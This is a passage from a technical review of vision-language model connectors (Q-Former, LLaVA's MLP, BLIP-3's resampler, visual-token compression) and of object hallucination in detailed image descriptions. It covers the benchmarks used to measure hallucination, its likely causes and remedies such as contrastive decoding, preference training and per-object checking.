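Zhu and colleagues also trained a version without the Q-Former, sending the encoder's vectors straight through the linear layer to Vicuna. Accuracy on A-OKVQA fell only to 56.9%, and on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photographs, it rose from 32.2% to 33.4%. The Q-Former, though trained on 129 million images, gave this small model almost no benefit on these tests.

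InstructBLIP, which Salesforce released a month later, also feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former alongside the 32 queries. The queries take in the instruction through self-attention and can then favour the relevant parts of the image during cross-attention. If the user asks about the colour of a couch, the queries can put more weight on the patches that show it. A version of BLIP-2 for answering questions had already done this, and InstructBLIP extends it to every task. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned only the Q-Former, on 13 datasets of captions, questions and conversations.

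On nocaps, InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL scored 119.9 on CIDEr. The pre-trained BLIP-2 with the same language model scored 104.5, and fine-tuning on COCO raised that to 121.6. InstructBLIP nearly matched the fine-tuned model with its image encoder still frozen. InstructBLIP's training data included COCO captions, so part of its gain probably comes from learning their style.

When the Q-Former did not receive the instruction, InstructBLIP's average score on four of its training datasets, including COCO captions, fell from 94.1 to 89.8. Its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 70.4% to 63.4%.

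### LLaVA passes on every patch

LLaVA, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, has no queries at all. The original version multiplies each patch vector by one trained matrix and gives the language model all the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a small feed-forward network, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in LLaVA-1.5:

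$$h_j=W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v_j)$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the vector for patch *j*, *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are trained matrices, and σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. The network processes each patch separately and produces one visual token for it, so the language model's attention has to pick out the relevant tokens. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives the language model 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, 18 times as many as in BLIP-2.

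With Vicuna-7B, whose word vectors hold 4,096 numbers, this network has about 21 million parameters, a fifth as many as the Q-Former uses for captioning. The first training stage trains only the network, on 558,000 image-text pairs, compared with BLIP-2's 129 million images. The second stage also trains the whole language model, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 665,000 questions and conversations. The two stages together took about 26 hours on eight A100s, or just under 9 GPU-days, compared with up to 144 for the largest BLIP-2.

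LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters scored 80.0% on VQAv2 and BLIP-2 scored 65.0%, but LLaVA-1.5 had trained on VQAv2 and BLIP-2 had not. InstructBLIP is a fairer comparison. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, trained on only some of InstructBLIP's datasets and using the same 224-pixel images, scored 50.0% on GQA, while an InstructBLIP with a language model twice as large scored 49.5%. This shows that a simple connector is sufficient, but it doesn't show that a simple connector is better, because the two models also differ in other ways. Enlarging the images raised the number of visual tokens from 256 to 576 but added only about one point on GQA.

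Liu and colleagues also found that InstructBLIP had trouble with answer length. When asked whether a picture was unusual and told to explain in detail, it answered only "yes". They blame training prompts that didn't make the expected answer length clear, and the frozen language model, which left the Q-Former's visual tokens to control the length. Freezing alone doesn't prevent long descriptions, though, since MiniGPT-4 produced them with a frozen language model, Vicuna.

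Later versions of LLaVA use even more tokens. LLaVA-NeXT cuts a large picture into tiles and encodes each one separately, along with a smaller copy of the whole picture. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), this gives up to five groups of 576 visual tokens, or 2,880 in total, which is 90 times as many as BLIP-2 uses.

### The case against the Q-Former

The Q-Former both reduces the number of vectors and selects which content to keep. *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this duplicates work, because the language model then has to extract meaning from a summary that has already lost some content. The paper calls this "double abstraction".

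To look for such losses, they measured how much each visual token contributed to the words of a description and how much each patch contributed to each visual token, then multiplied the two tables of values to trace the words back to the patches. One photograph shows several remote controls, one with purple and red buttons. With a plain linear connector, the description of those buttons traced back to the correct remote. With a Q-Former that reduced 576 vectors to 64, several queries covered nearly the same area, none preserved the coloured buttons, and the words traced back to the wrong places.

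The Q-Former also makes position harder to preserve. LLaVA's visual tokens follow the order of the image grid, so a token's place in the sequence shows where its patch was. Each Q-Former query instead averages over the whole image, with weights that change from image to image. The patch vectors contain positional information, but the Q-Former has to be trained to keep it in its output.

Yao and colleagues tested a connector that only reduces the number of tokens. It divides the 24 × 24 grid into blocks of four neighbouring patches, averages each block, and passes the 144 results through linear layers. The averaging has no trained parameters. They compared this connector with a 144-query Q-Former and a linear connector, using otherwise identical models trained on LLaVA-1.5's data. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate an object from a phrase describing it, and VizWiz contains questions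 that blind people asked about their own photographs.

| Connector | Visual tokens | RefCOCO | VQAv2 | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 576 | 46.9 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Averaging | 144 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |

The Q-Former scored lowest wherever position or small detail mattered, and led only on VizWiz, by a small margin. On six sets of questions about location and spatial relations, its mean score was 40.9, compared with 56.0 for averaging and 56.4 for a linear connector with all 576 tokens.

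The Q-Former in this test had two layers instead of BLIP-2's 12 blocks. It started from BLIP-2's weights but then trained on 558,000 pairs, less than half a percent of BLIP-2's data. Yao and colleagues limit their claim to projects with little data and computing power, and they cite earlier work finding that the connector's design matters little when both are plentiful. They also expect averaging to erase fine detail if it reduces the tokens much further. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a Q-Former is hard to train with little data and computing power, but weaker evidence about a fully trained one.

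Changing the language model also takes more work with a Q-Former. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) notes that the second training stage is specific to one language model, so developers have to repeat it for each new one.

### Salesforce replaces it in BLIP-3

Salesforce itself dropped the Q-Former in 2024. In *BLIP-3*, which describes a model family also called xGen-MM, Xue, Shu and colleagues (2024) write that the Q-Former and its three losses made it harder to train on a larger scale. They add that BLIP-2 accepted only one image at a time and that its training data lacked size, quality and variety.

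BLIP-3 replaces the Q-Former with a perceiver resampler, the type of connector used in Flamingo. The resampler has learned queries like the Q-Former's but no text path. Every training stage uses only the ordinary next-word loss. The image encoder stays frozen, while the resampler and the language model, from Microsoft's Phi-3 series, are trained together. The first stage covers about 100 billion tokens of text and images, including web pages that mix several images with text.

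BLIP-3 and LLaVA train without the contrastive and matching losses that the BLIP-2 paper presents as essential, but both update their language model during at least part of training. A separate training stage with those losses may be needed only when the language model can't adapt to the visual tokens.

BLIP-3 also cuts large images into tiles. The encoder produces 729 vectors for each tile and the resampler reduces them to 128. With twelve tiles and a reduced copy of the whole picture, the language model receives 1,664 visual tokens instead of 9,477. Xue and colleagues compared the resampler with an MLP that merges each block of four patches into one token:

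| Type of question | Resampler, 5.7 times fewer tokens | MLP with merging, 4 times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 63.1 | 61.7 |
| Reading text | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Science and mathematics | 43.4 | 41.8 |

The resampler was again weaker at reading text, but by less than two points, and some of that gap may come from its stronger compression. With far more training data than in the DeCo test, learned queries performed nearly as well as merging or better, which supports the view that too little data was the Q-Former's main problem in that test. Giving the resampler the user's instruction, as InstructBLIP does, made no significant difference, so the team left it out.

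### What visual tokens cost

A simple question takes a few dozen text tokens, so when an image takes hundreds of visual tokens, most of the language model's computation goes to the image. In *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024) estimate that this computation is proportional to *N*(*Q* + *V*), where *N* is the number of parameters in the language model, *Q* the number of text tokens and *V* the number of visual tokens. If the text is short, a model with half as many visual tokens can therefore use a language model twice as large for about the same computation.

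To find the better use of a fixed budget, the team trained LLaVA-style models with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and between 1 and 576 visual tokens. They then fitted a formula to the average error on nine benchmarks, most of which test reasoning about images:

$$\text{error}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{B}{V^{\beta}}+D$$

*A*, *B* and *D* are constants, and *D* is the error that remains however large *N* and *V* become. The fit gave α = 0.077 and β = 0.015. Doubling the size of the language model therefore multiplies the rest of the error by 2<sup>−0.077</sup>, or about 0.95, and halving the number of visual tokens multiplies it by 2<sup>0.015</sup>, or about 1.01. Doing both lowers that part of the error by about 4% and takes about the same amount of computation. The formula predicted the results of a 14-billion-parameter model to within 2%.

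If the question is always the same and the program can store its processed form, the best choice by this formula is a single visual token and the largest language model the budget allows. With 50 new text tokens per question, the best choice is about 16 visual tokens.

The fit was different for tasks that require reading text, with α = 0.029 and β = 0.048 on TextVQA and DocVQA, whose questions are about scanned documents. With these values, halving the number of visual tokens to double the size of the language model raises the error by about 1%, so it is better to keep as many visual tokens as possible.

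The benchmarks also vary in how much they depend on the picture. The table gives scores for LLaVA-1.5 and the team's compression method, both using the same 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Visual tokens | GQA | VQAv2 | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 66.8 | 58.2 |
| 36 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 70.6 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 46.8 |
| None | 37.7 | 41.0 | 63.6 | 41.7 |

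The model scored 63.6% on ScienceQA without any image, so this benchmark, one of the nine used in the fit, is a poor test of how many visual tokens a model needs. Including it makes strong compression look less harmful than it is.

None of the nine benchmarks tests captioning. They require short answers, and the team left answer tokens out of its compute estimate. A detailed description may run to a few hundred tokens, which add to the fixed compute as a long question does, and the optimal number of visual tokens under the formula rises with that fixed compute. A detailed description also depends on small objects and written words. The advice to use very few visual tokens therefore probably suits one-sentence captions better than detailed descriptions.

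### Ways of compressing, compared in 2026

*QMoP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which abilities suffer under different kinds of compression. Pooling merges neighbouring patches, as in the DeCo experiment. Resampling uses learned queries, as in the Q-Former. Pruning scores the patch vectors and discards the low-scoring ones. For the comparison, the group built VTCBench by selecting just over 1,000 questions from six existing datasets and dividing them among five abilities. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

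| | No compression | Resampling | Pooling | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the whole scene | 56.1 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| Position and counting | 47.4 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Reasoning and common sense | 65.9 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Style and emotion | 72.0 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Small details | 60.9 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 60.5 |

Each ability is tested with a few hundred questions at most, so differences of one or two points mean little. The largest loss is in small details, where resampling loses six points and pruning loses almost none. This matches what Yao and colleagues found about fine detail, but not about position, where resampling scored only about one point below the uncompressed model.

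The group's own connector, QMoP, contains all three methods. A small network uses the image and the question to decide how much weight each one gets. QMoP reached 100.7% of LLaVA-1.5's average score on ten other benchmarks with 144 visual tokens, 95.0% with 36 tokens (close to BLIP-2's number), and 91.7% with four.

Cutting tokens saved less time than the drop in calculations suggests. Going from 576 tokens to 144 removed three quarters of the calculations, but the time to answer the VQAv2 test questions fell only from 185 minutes to 149. Answering them took 140 minutes with 64 tokens and 137 with four. One likely reason is that the image encoder has to process the whole picture however few tokens come out, and the formula from 2024 leaves out that work. For short answers from a model of this size, there is little reason to go below about 64 tokens.

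### Connectors in recent open models

Most recent open models use LLaVA's layout. *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (Chen, 2026) counts Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL series and the InternVL2.5 series among the models with this layout, and *Script* (2025) reports that the successor to InternVL2.5 also uses an MLP connector. Alibaba's first Qwen-VL, from 2023, still used learned queries, which its developers trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs.

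AuroraEdge-V-2B, a model for small devices released in January 2026, combines several of these ideas. A two-layer MLP converts up to 256 patch vectors, and a second small network compresses them to 64 visual tokens. To make up for the information lost in compression, a third module uses cross-attention to add information from the uncompressed vectors to the user's text tokens. Training begins as in BLIP-2, with the image encoder and the language model frozen while the connecting parts learn from captioned images. The second stage also trains the language model, and the third trains the image encoder as well, with update steps a thousand times smaller than in the first.

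| Model | Connector | Visual tokens per image | Language model | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 32 | frozen | frozen, except when fine-tuned on COCO |
| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2's Q-Former and a new linear layer | 32 | frozen | frozen |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former that also receives the instruction | 32 | frozen | frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5 | two-layer MLP | 576 | trained | frozen |
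| BLIP-3 | resampler with learned queries | 128 per tile | trained | frozen |
| AuroraEdge-V-2B | two-layer MLP, then compression | 64 | trained from stage two | trained in stage three |

All of these models keep BLIP-2's three-part layout and its practice of placing visual tokens in the language model's input. Freezing is now mainly a first training stage that protects the large networks while the connector is still untrained. Learned queries are still used where many images or tiles would otherwise produce too many tokens.

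Developers can also still build a model from parts that others have trained, which was one of BLIP-2's main attractions. *Mordal* (He, Jang and Chowdhury, 2025) combined seven image encoders with seven language models and trained all 49 pairs on the same data. No pair was best at everything. With the same CLIP encoder, replacing Vicuna with the newer Llama 3 raised accuracy on ScienceQA from 70.4% to 75.7% but lowered it on GQA from 61.5% to 55.8%.

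## 2023 to 2026: longer descriptions contain more invented detail

In 2023, developers began tuning VLMs to follow written instructions, and many of these models describe a photograph in a paragraph rather than a sentence. The longer descriptions contain more errors. When four open models described COCO photographs in detail, between a quarter and a half of the descriptions named at least one object that wasn't in the photograph, and the risk rose steeply towards the end of the text. Several methods can remove most of the invented objects, but at full strength they also remove many real ones.

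### Short and long prompts

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues gave five of these models two prompts for COCO photographs, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". They calculated CHAIR-s, the share of captions that name at least one object from COCO's 80 types that isn't in the photograph.

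| Model | Average length, "short caption" | CHAIR-s | Average length, "brief description" | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| LLaVA, original version | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |

Both prompts ask for a short text, but four of the five models wrote much more when the prompt used the word "description", and their rates of invented detail roughly doubled or tripled. BLIP-large's rate for one-sentence captions in 2022 was 8.8%.

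Longer descriptions mention more objects, which gives a model more chances to invent one. The share of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR-i) also rose with length, from 10.5% to 18.8% for LLaVA and from 14.8% to 30.2% for mPLUG-Owl. The additional objects were therefore less reliable than those in the shorter descriptions.

InstructBLIP scored far better than the rest on this test, but its captions ran to about eight words under both prompts, so the test didn't measure its accuracy in long descriptions.

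### Comparing models at equal length

Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, introduced a method called LeHaCE to separate a model's accuracy from its wordiness. They gave twelve VLMs 25 different prompts for the same 256 COCO photographs. Each prompt produces one average length and one CHAIR rate, so each model has 25 points on a graph, through which the researchers fit a straight line:

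$$\text{rate}(\ell)=\alpha+\beta\,\ell$$

Here ℓ is the length in words and β is the increase in the rate per additional word. For CHAIR-s, the correlation between length and rate was at least 0.91 for every model. The line estimates the rate at any length within the range that the prompts covered, so models can be compared at the same length, such as 20 or 80 words.

| CHAIR-s | COCO, 20 words | COCO, 40 words | COCO, 80 words | nocaps, 80 words |
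|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6% | 16.2% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 6.2% | 15.3% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 8.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% | 58.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.3% | 15.7% | 28.6% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA | 14.5% | 20.3% | 32.0% | 53.4% |

In the earlier test with the "brief description" prompt, InstructBLIP's hallucination rate was about a ninth of MiniGPT-4's, but at 80 words InstructBLIP's rate is higher. The line for InstructBLIP is 0.531ℓ − 5.0 and the line for MiniGPT-4 is 0.322ℓ + 2.8, where ℓ is the description's length in words, so they cross at about 37 words. At least for photographs like COCO's, InstructBLIP is therefore the better choice for short captions and MiniGPT-4 for detailed descriptions.

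The ranking also depends on the images. Google's Gemini Pro Vision, the only closed model in the study, had the lowest rate of the twelve for 80-word descriptions on COCO but the eighth lowest on nocaps, which contains many objects that COCO lacks. All twelve models had higher rates on nocaps at every length listed. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that VLMs usually train on COCO.

The lines also give a rough estimate of how often objects mentioned near the end of a long description are invented. InstructBLIP's CHAIR-i, an average over all the objects in the text, rises from 2.4% at 20 words to 10.6% at 80. If the number of objects grows in proportion to length, the rate among the objects that the latest words add is α + 2βℓ. For InstructBLIP at 80 words, that is about 22%, twice the average. The estimate is rough because the points come from different prompts rather than from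 the beginnings and ends of the same descriptions.

### POPE asks about one object at a time

CHAIR scores change with the wording of the prompt, so Li, Du and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on captions. In POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the model must answer yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The test uses 500 COCO images, each with more than three labelled objects, and six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

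There are three versions of the test, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. Suppose a photograph shows a person, a table, a pizza and a cup:

- The random set picks any absent object, perhaps a zebra.
- The popular set picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset, perhaps a car.
- The adversarial set picks the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the picture, perhaps a fork.

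Each version has 3,000 questions, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA, original version | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 98.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

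Three of the models answered "yes" to nearly every question. InstructBLIP was less biased, but most of its errors were also wrong "yes" answers. Its accuracy and recall imply that it answered "yes" for 16% of the absent objects in the random set and 45% of those in the adversarial set. In both sets, it found about 93% of the objects that were present.

Papers often report POPE results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and can hide the bias. A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. The original LLaVA scored only 2 points higher on the random set, at 68.7. Li, Du and colleagues also present POPE as more stable than CHAIR, because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 under four wordings of the question while its CHAIR-i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. Some of that stability must come from LLaVA giving the same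 answer to almost every question.

Later models do much better. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured an average accuracy of 84.2% over the three question sets for the unmodified 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 (LLaVA-1.5-7B).

As scores rise, errors in the answer key matter more. POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, and RePOPE (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) is a version with corrected labels. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) scored the same LLaVA-1.5-7B answers against both. The F1 was 85.8 with the original labels and 90.6 with the corrected ones, so about a third of the model's apparent shortfall from 100 came from label errors.

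A good POPE score also doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. Li, Du and colleagues found that the yes-or-no answers of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 closely agreed with their captions. Of the 1,445 objects for which MiniGPT-4 answered "no", it had mentioned only five in its captions. But Wang and Lai separately asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba, about objects each had invented in its detailed descriptions, and the models correctly answered "no" for 44% to 62% of them.

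### Rates for recent open models

Wang and Lai also measured how often four unmodified models invent objects when told to describe an image in detail. The models were LLaVA-1.5 (2023), Qwen2.5-VL (2025), Qwen3-VL (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026). They used 500 COCO photographs and allowed up to 512 tokens per description.

| Model | Average length in tokens | CHAIR-s, standard count | CHAIR-s, corrected count | Invented share of different objects named | Labelled objects named |
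|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 118 | 50.0% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 34.4% | 26.6% | 13.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 402 | 57.8% | 46.0% | 20.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 437 | 58.0% | 46.4% | 22.3% | 79.5% |

CHAIR's program counts the colour orange as a fruit, counts verb forms such as "seated" as objects, and counts objects in phrases like "no dog". The corrected count removes these mistakes, which account for 9 of LLaVA-1.5's 431 supposed inventions but 127 of Qwen3-VL's 440. Qwen3-VL therefore looks worse than the older LLaVA-1.5 on the standard count but slightly better on the corrected one.

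The column for different objects, calculated from the totals that Wang and Lai report, counts each object once per description. Its values are much higher than CHAIR-i, which is 14.0% for LLaVA-1.5, because CHAIR-i counts every mention. A description may mention a real couch three times, but models usually mention an invented object only once.

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted first mentions the same way on 5,000 COCO photographs and got similar rates, 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Across their six models, rates ranged from 15.1% for Google's small Gemma 4 model to 26.2% for InstructBLIP.

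Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 wrote three to four times as much as LLaVA-1.5 without inventing more objects from COCO's list, so they are more accurate for their length. They also named no more of COCO's labelled objects, because LLaVA-1.5 already named four fifths of them. The longer descriptions did name more objects on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with a longer list of objects, where Qwen3-VL-8B named 74.5% of the labelled objects and LLaVA-1.5-7B named 51.7%. The rate of inventions per object was almost the same for both (7.6% and 7.7%), but 60.1% of Qwen3-VL's descriptions contained at least one, compared with 36.0% of LLaVA-1.5's.

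Even AMBER's list misses many of the objects models invent. For 500 AMBER images, Wang and Lai had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 compare every noun in Qwen3-VL's descriptions with the picture. Both runs judged 312 objects absent, and 153 of those were not on AMBER's list. A user can therefore expect roughly twice as many invented objects as the benchmark counts.

All of these models have at most 13 billion parameters. The rates don't apply to the much larger closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

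### What causes the inventions

Researchers have proposed four main causes of invented detail: objects that often occur together in the training data, the model's growing reliance on the text it has already written, weak image features, and errors in the training captions. The evidence is best for the first two, though both are more complicated than they sound.

Models tend to invent objects that are common or that usually appear with the visible ones. In the 2023 tests, 42% to 55% of the objects that four models invented were among the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 types. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten types that most often accompany one. Ten types would account for about 13% if inventions were spread evenly over all 80. The absent objects in POPE's adversarial set are ones that usually occur with the visible objects, and InstructBLIP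 accepted them almost three times as often as it accepted absent objects picked at random.

Models also invent more detail as a description goes on. Wang and Lai split descriptions from four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, into thirds. Depending on the model, 3% to 8% of the objects mentioned in the first third were invented, compared with 21% to 41% in the last third.

The effect is strong enough that an object's position in the text predicts whether it is really in the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 50%. Position alone scored 79.7% on average across six models, while the best of seven published detectors, which use signals from inside the model or its word probabilities, scored 81.3%.

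One explanation is that a model relies more on its own text and less on the picture as it writes. To find such errors, Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, gave the model its finished description and checked whether it still predicted the invented word. When it did, the word probably came from the preceding text, since the grey image contained nothing to recognise. They also tested the detectors this way. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, two detectors that track the model's attention worked almost as well with the grey image as with the photograph, which suggests that they mostly responded to an object's position in the description rather than to the picture.

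Wang and Lai tested the influence of the written text more directly. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL twice whether each object was in the image, once with only the image and once with the description up to that point added. Adding the text raised the share of invented objects that got a "yes" by 6 to 10 percentage points, and changed the share for real objects by at most 2 points. But only 14% to 24% of the inventions that the models had denied without the text changed to "yes" with it, so the text doesn't explain most of the errors.

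Another explanation is that models describe large, obvious things first and leave small, unclear ones for the end. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by prompting models to start with the smallest and least obvious things. Invented details then appeared much earlier, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B the position of a word no longer predicted them better than the probability the model had given the word. Objects mentioned late may therefore be unreliable partly because they are hard to recognise.

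Models still attend to the image when they invent objects. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to its visual tokens while writing each object in 5,000 COCO descriptions. On average, the model gave these tokens more attention when writing real objects than invented ones, as earlier studies had found. But at most positions in the text, it gave them at least as much attention when writing invented objects.

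Both results can be true because attention to the image falls as the text gets longer, and invented objects tend to appear late. Suppose real objects get an average attention of 0.20 early in the text and 0.10 late, while invented ones get 0.21 and 0.11. If 80% of the real objects appear early but only 20% of the invented ones do, the overall averages are 0.18 for real objects and 0.13 for invented ones, even though the invented ones got more attention at each stage. High attention also doesn't mean that the model recognised anything, because some visual tokens attract attention without carrying useful information.

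Weak image features probably explain some of the remaining errors. When Wang and Lai asked about invented objects using the image without any text, the models still answered "yes" for 38% to 56% of them. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 124 artificial scenes to separate errors caused by poor recognition from those caused by misleading text. Each scene contains an object that is unusual for its setting, and the researchers edited out another that would normally be there. They asked about both objects while adding increasingly confident false statements, such as "I am certain there is no [object]". They also showed the unusual object in close-ups without these statements.

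LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to recognise the unusual object in 32% of the close-ups, and the 13-billion-parameter version in 22%. But the larger version was easier to mislead. It scored 14.0 and the smaller one 21.8, on a scale where 100 means no errors at any level of false confidence. Across all the models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, larger models were better at recognising the close-ups but not consistently harder to mislead. The test consists only of yes-or-no questions about deliberately odd scenes, so these scores are not error rates for descriptions.

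The evidence that errors in training captions cause models to invent details is weaker. Li, Du and colleagues point out that InstructBLIP learned from short texts in public datasets, while most of its rivals learned from long texts that language models had written without access to the images. Such texts can include details that aren't in the picture, and a model trained on them might learn to invent details too. But this argument is based on InstructBLIP's low CHAIR rate, and at 80 words InstructBLIP did worse than MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. The short training texts may mainly have taught it to write short captions.

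### Visual contrastive decoding

Some remedies change how a finished model picks its words. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Sicong Leng and colleagues published in 2024, the program compares the model's preferences for the real picture with its preferences for a degraded copy:

1. Add random noise to the image until most of its content is unrecognisable.
2. For the next word, have the model score every candidate twice, with the real image *v* and with the noisy copy *v′*.
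3. Combine the two scores so that words that depend on the real image gain and words that don't depend on it lose.
4. Pick a word by the combined score, leaving out words that were very unlikely with the real image, and repeat.

If *s*(*y*) is the model's score for the word *y*, the combined score is

$$s_{\text{VCD}}(y)=(1+\alpha)\,s(y\mid v)-\alpha\,s(y\mid v')$$

where α sets the strength. Suppose a model has written "a plate, a knife and a", and the photograph shows a cup but no fork. With the real image, "fork" scores 3.0 and "cup" scores 2.8, so the model would write "fork". With the noisy copy, "fork" still scores 2.6, because it often follows "knife", but "cup" drops to 1.0. With α = 1, "fork" gets 6.0 − 2.6 = 3.4 and "cup" gets 5.6 − 1.0 = 4.6, so the program writes "cup".

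*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) compares VCD with another method on 27,000 POPE questions about images from three datasets. The other method's accuracy on the three datasets was 5.5, 7.9 and 6.7 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's and 1.0, 4.5 and 2.7 points higher than VCD's, which implies that VCD gained about 4.5, 3.4 and 4.1 points.

Those gains are for yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how many real objects VCD would leave out of a description. The formula penalises any word the model would have chosen without a clear picture, and many such words are true. For example, the model may add a table to a description of a plate, which would usually be correct. VCD also needs a second calculation for every word, which slows the model down.

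### Preference training

Other remedies retrain the model on pairs of descriptions of the same image, one better than the other. For RLHF-V, people correct the false passages in a model's descriptions, and the corrected text becomes the better description. RLAIF-V creates its pairs automatically. The model writes several descriptions, a program splits each into single claims, and a VLM checks each claim against the image. The description with fewer rejected claims counts as the better one.

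A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which uses this loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the better description and *y<sub>l</sub>* the worse one, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability the original model assigns to a text, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model in training assigns to it. β multiplies the bracket, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better description and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41.

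The loss does not reward a model for mentioning more, so if the better descriptions are mostly those with the doubtful sentences deleted, the model can lower the loss by writing less. This fits the results in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, where stopping the original model earlier achieved much of the same improvement.

### Checking each object during writing

CLOSE, the method that Wang and Lai propose, uses the gap between what models write and what they answer. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works as follows:

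1. When the model writes an object from a given list for the first time, the program pauses, gives the model only the image and the question "Is there a … in this image?", and records the probability of "yes".
2. A small classifier reads the model's internal numbers at that word and gives a second estimate of the risk. Wang and Lai trained it without human labels.
3. The program ranks both scores against those of objects from earlier images and combines them, with a weight of 0.7 on the question and 0.3 on the classifier.
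4. If the object falls within the riskiest share, which the user sets, the program deletes the word, blocks its other spellings and lets the model continue from there.

Ranking matters because some models answer more confidently than others. Refusing the riskiest 35% of objects would mean rejecting those with a "yes" probability below 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 but below 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL. The checks made the models 7% to 20% slower on COCO.

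| COCO, 500 photographs | Share of objects to refuse | CHAIR-s, corrected count | Labelled objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 49.4% | 80.1% |
| | 20% | 28.2% | 77.8% |
| | 40% | 5.4% | 63.0% |
| | 50% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 46.0% | 78.8% |
| | 20% | 12.4% | 76.2% |
| | 35% | 2.6% | 66.7% |

Refusing a fifth of the objects reduces coverage only slightly and removes many invented objects, particularly for Qwen3-VL. Refusing more removes nearly all the invented objects but also a large share of the real ones. The descriptions stayed almost as long, so unlike the preference-trained models, CLOSE did not get its results mainly by ending descriptions early.

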